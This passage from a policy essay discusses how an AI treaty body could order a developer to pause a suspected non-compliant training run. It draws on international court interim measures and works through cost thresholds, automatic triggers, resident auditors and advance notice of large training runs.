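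None of this measures how dangerous a model is, which depends on what it knows, who can use it and how well its safeguards work. A small model trained on biological data might help someone design a pathogen even if it fails at an hour-long programming task, and a model that can program for a week may do no harm under close supervision. The formula also leaves out the most important date in Country B's case, the day the developer finishes the model. That day falls between day 80 and day 100, yet moving the ruling from day 80 to day 100 adds only a factor of 1.1 to the growth.

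### Pausing a run before anyone proves a breach

Courts have the same problem when one side could execute a prisoner or open a factory before the judges decide. The International Court of Justice usually takes years over a case but can order provisional measures in the meantime. It can do so without deciding who is right, if it appears to have jurisdiction, the rights in question are plausible, the measures would protect those rights, and there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm.

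The court can issue these orders within a day. On 2 March 1999 Germany asked it to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen whom the authorities had not told of his right to contact his consulate. The court ordered a delay the next day, but Arizona executed him that evening. In 2001 the judges ruled that such orders are legally binding. In March 2022 the court took less than three weeks to order Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine, and Russia ignored the order.

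The European Court of Human Rights has had more success with interim measures, because its member states usually obey them. On 14 June 2022 it told Britain not to send an Iraqi asylum seeker to Rwanda that night. Further legal challenges followed within hours, and the flight never left. The UN's human rights committees also request interim measures, but governments sometimes ignore them.

An interim order can also require less than a halt. In November 2001 Ireland asked the Law of the Sea tribunal to stop Britain from opening a plant at Sellafield that would make reactor fuel from plutonium. The tribunal took 24 days to decide. It ordered the two countries to share information and work together to prevent pollution of the Irish Sea, but did not find the situation urgent enough to stop the plant.

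An AI treaty could likewise let the secretariat order a developer, within hours and on plausible evidence, to save its logs and partly trained copies of the model. A pause costs more. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day, or $48 million for ten days. The developer could resume from the last saved copy, so it would lose time but little work. Weighing a pause against the harm it might prevent gives a minimum level of suspicion:

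lowest probability of a breach that justifies a pause = cost of the pause ÷ (cost of the pause + harm prevented)

If stopping a real breach is worth $1 billion (an invented figure), a ten-day pause makes sense when the chance of a breach is at least about 5%. A 90-day pause would cost $432 million and require a chance of about 30%. Whatever stopping a breach is worth, a longer pause needs stronger evidence. But if the chance of a breach is only 5%, 19 of every 20 pauses would stop an innocent developer. Governments might accept that for occasional pauses of a few days, but not every month.

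Rivals would be tempted to abuse the procedure, since delaying a competitor by ten days could be worth far more to them than $48 million. In many countries, a company that asks a court for an urgent injunction must promise to pay for the damage if it turns out to be wrong. Country B could make a similar promise. The treaty body could waive it if its own analysts shared the suspicion, so that poor countries could still complain. The secretariat should decide on the pause. A yearly limit on requests would make it harder to harass one developer.

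Outsiders could partly check that the developer had obeyed, because idle chips draw much less power. They could not easily tell whether it had moved the job to another site, so the order should also forbid copying the model out of the building.

### Triggers, resident inspectors and advance notice

Requiring a vote on each pause would lose much of the time saved. MIRI's draft gives the head of the secretariat emergency power over compute thresholds, and a treaty could let the same official pause a run for ten days. The treaty could also make the pause automatic if Country A missed the five-day deadline or refused inspectors for 24 hours. Avoiding a vote would matter most in a council of two, where the accused could otherwise block the pause.

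An automatic rule applies equally to a disorganised ministry and a deliberate cheat. It should therefore depend on facts that nobody can seriously dispute, such as a missed deadline, and not on a jump in electricity use, which might have an innocent cause. The pause should end as soon as inspectors have read the logs and found no breach, so that an innocent developer has a reason to let them in quickly. Otherwise, either of two rivals could keep the other's data centre idle by refusing to agree that the matter was closed.

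Inspectors already working at a site could save most of the five days the chemical rules allow before access. Article IX of MIRI's draft would place auditors inside selected high-risk organisations, as the US Department of Energy keeps offices at nuclear laboratories run by contractors. At a declared data centre, an auditor could read the job log on the day Country B raised its doubts. A hidden site would have no auditor, so governments would still need challenge inspections. Permanent access also exposes more secrets than occasional visits, and auditors who stay for years may become too friendly with the staff.

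With advance notice, governments could raise a dispute before training begins. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, including the launch and impact areas. Training takes longer to organise, so developers could give 30 days' notice of any run above the reporting threshold. If another government objected on the first day of that notice, even the chemical convention's 60-day wait and 30-day summons would bring all the parties together on day 60 of the run, with a month of training left.

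The developer in Country A would presumably give no notice. But the missing notice would itself be a breach from the first day, and inspectors would only need evidence that a run of that size was under way, not an estimate of its final compute. Competitors could learn from an honest developer's notice when a new model was coming. To prevent this, developers could send the notice to the secretariat in confidence, with a date and a compute band, and other governments would see it only if a dispute arose.
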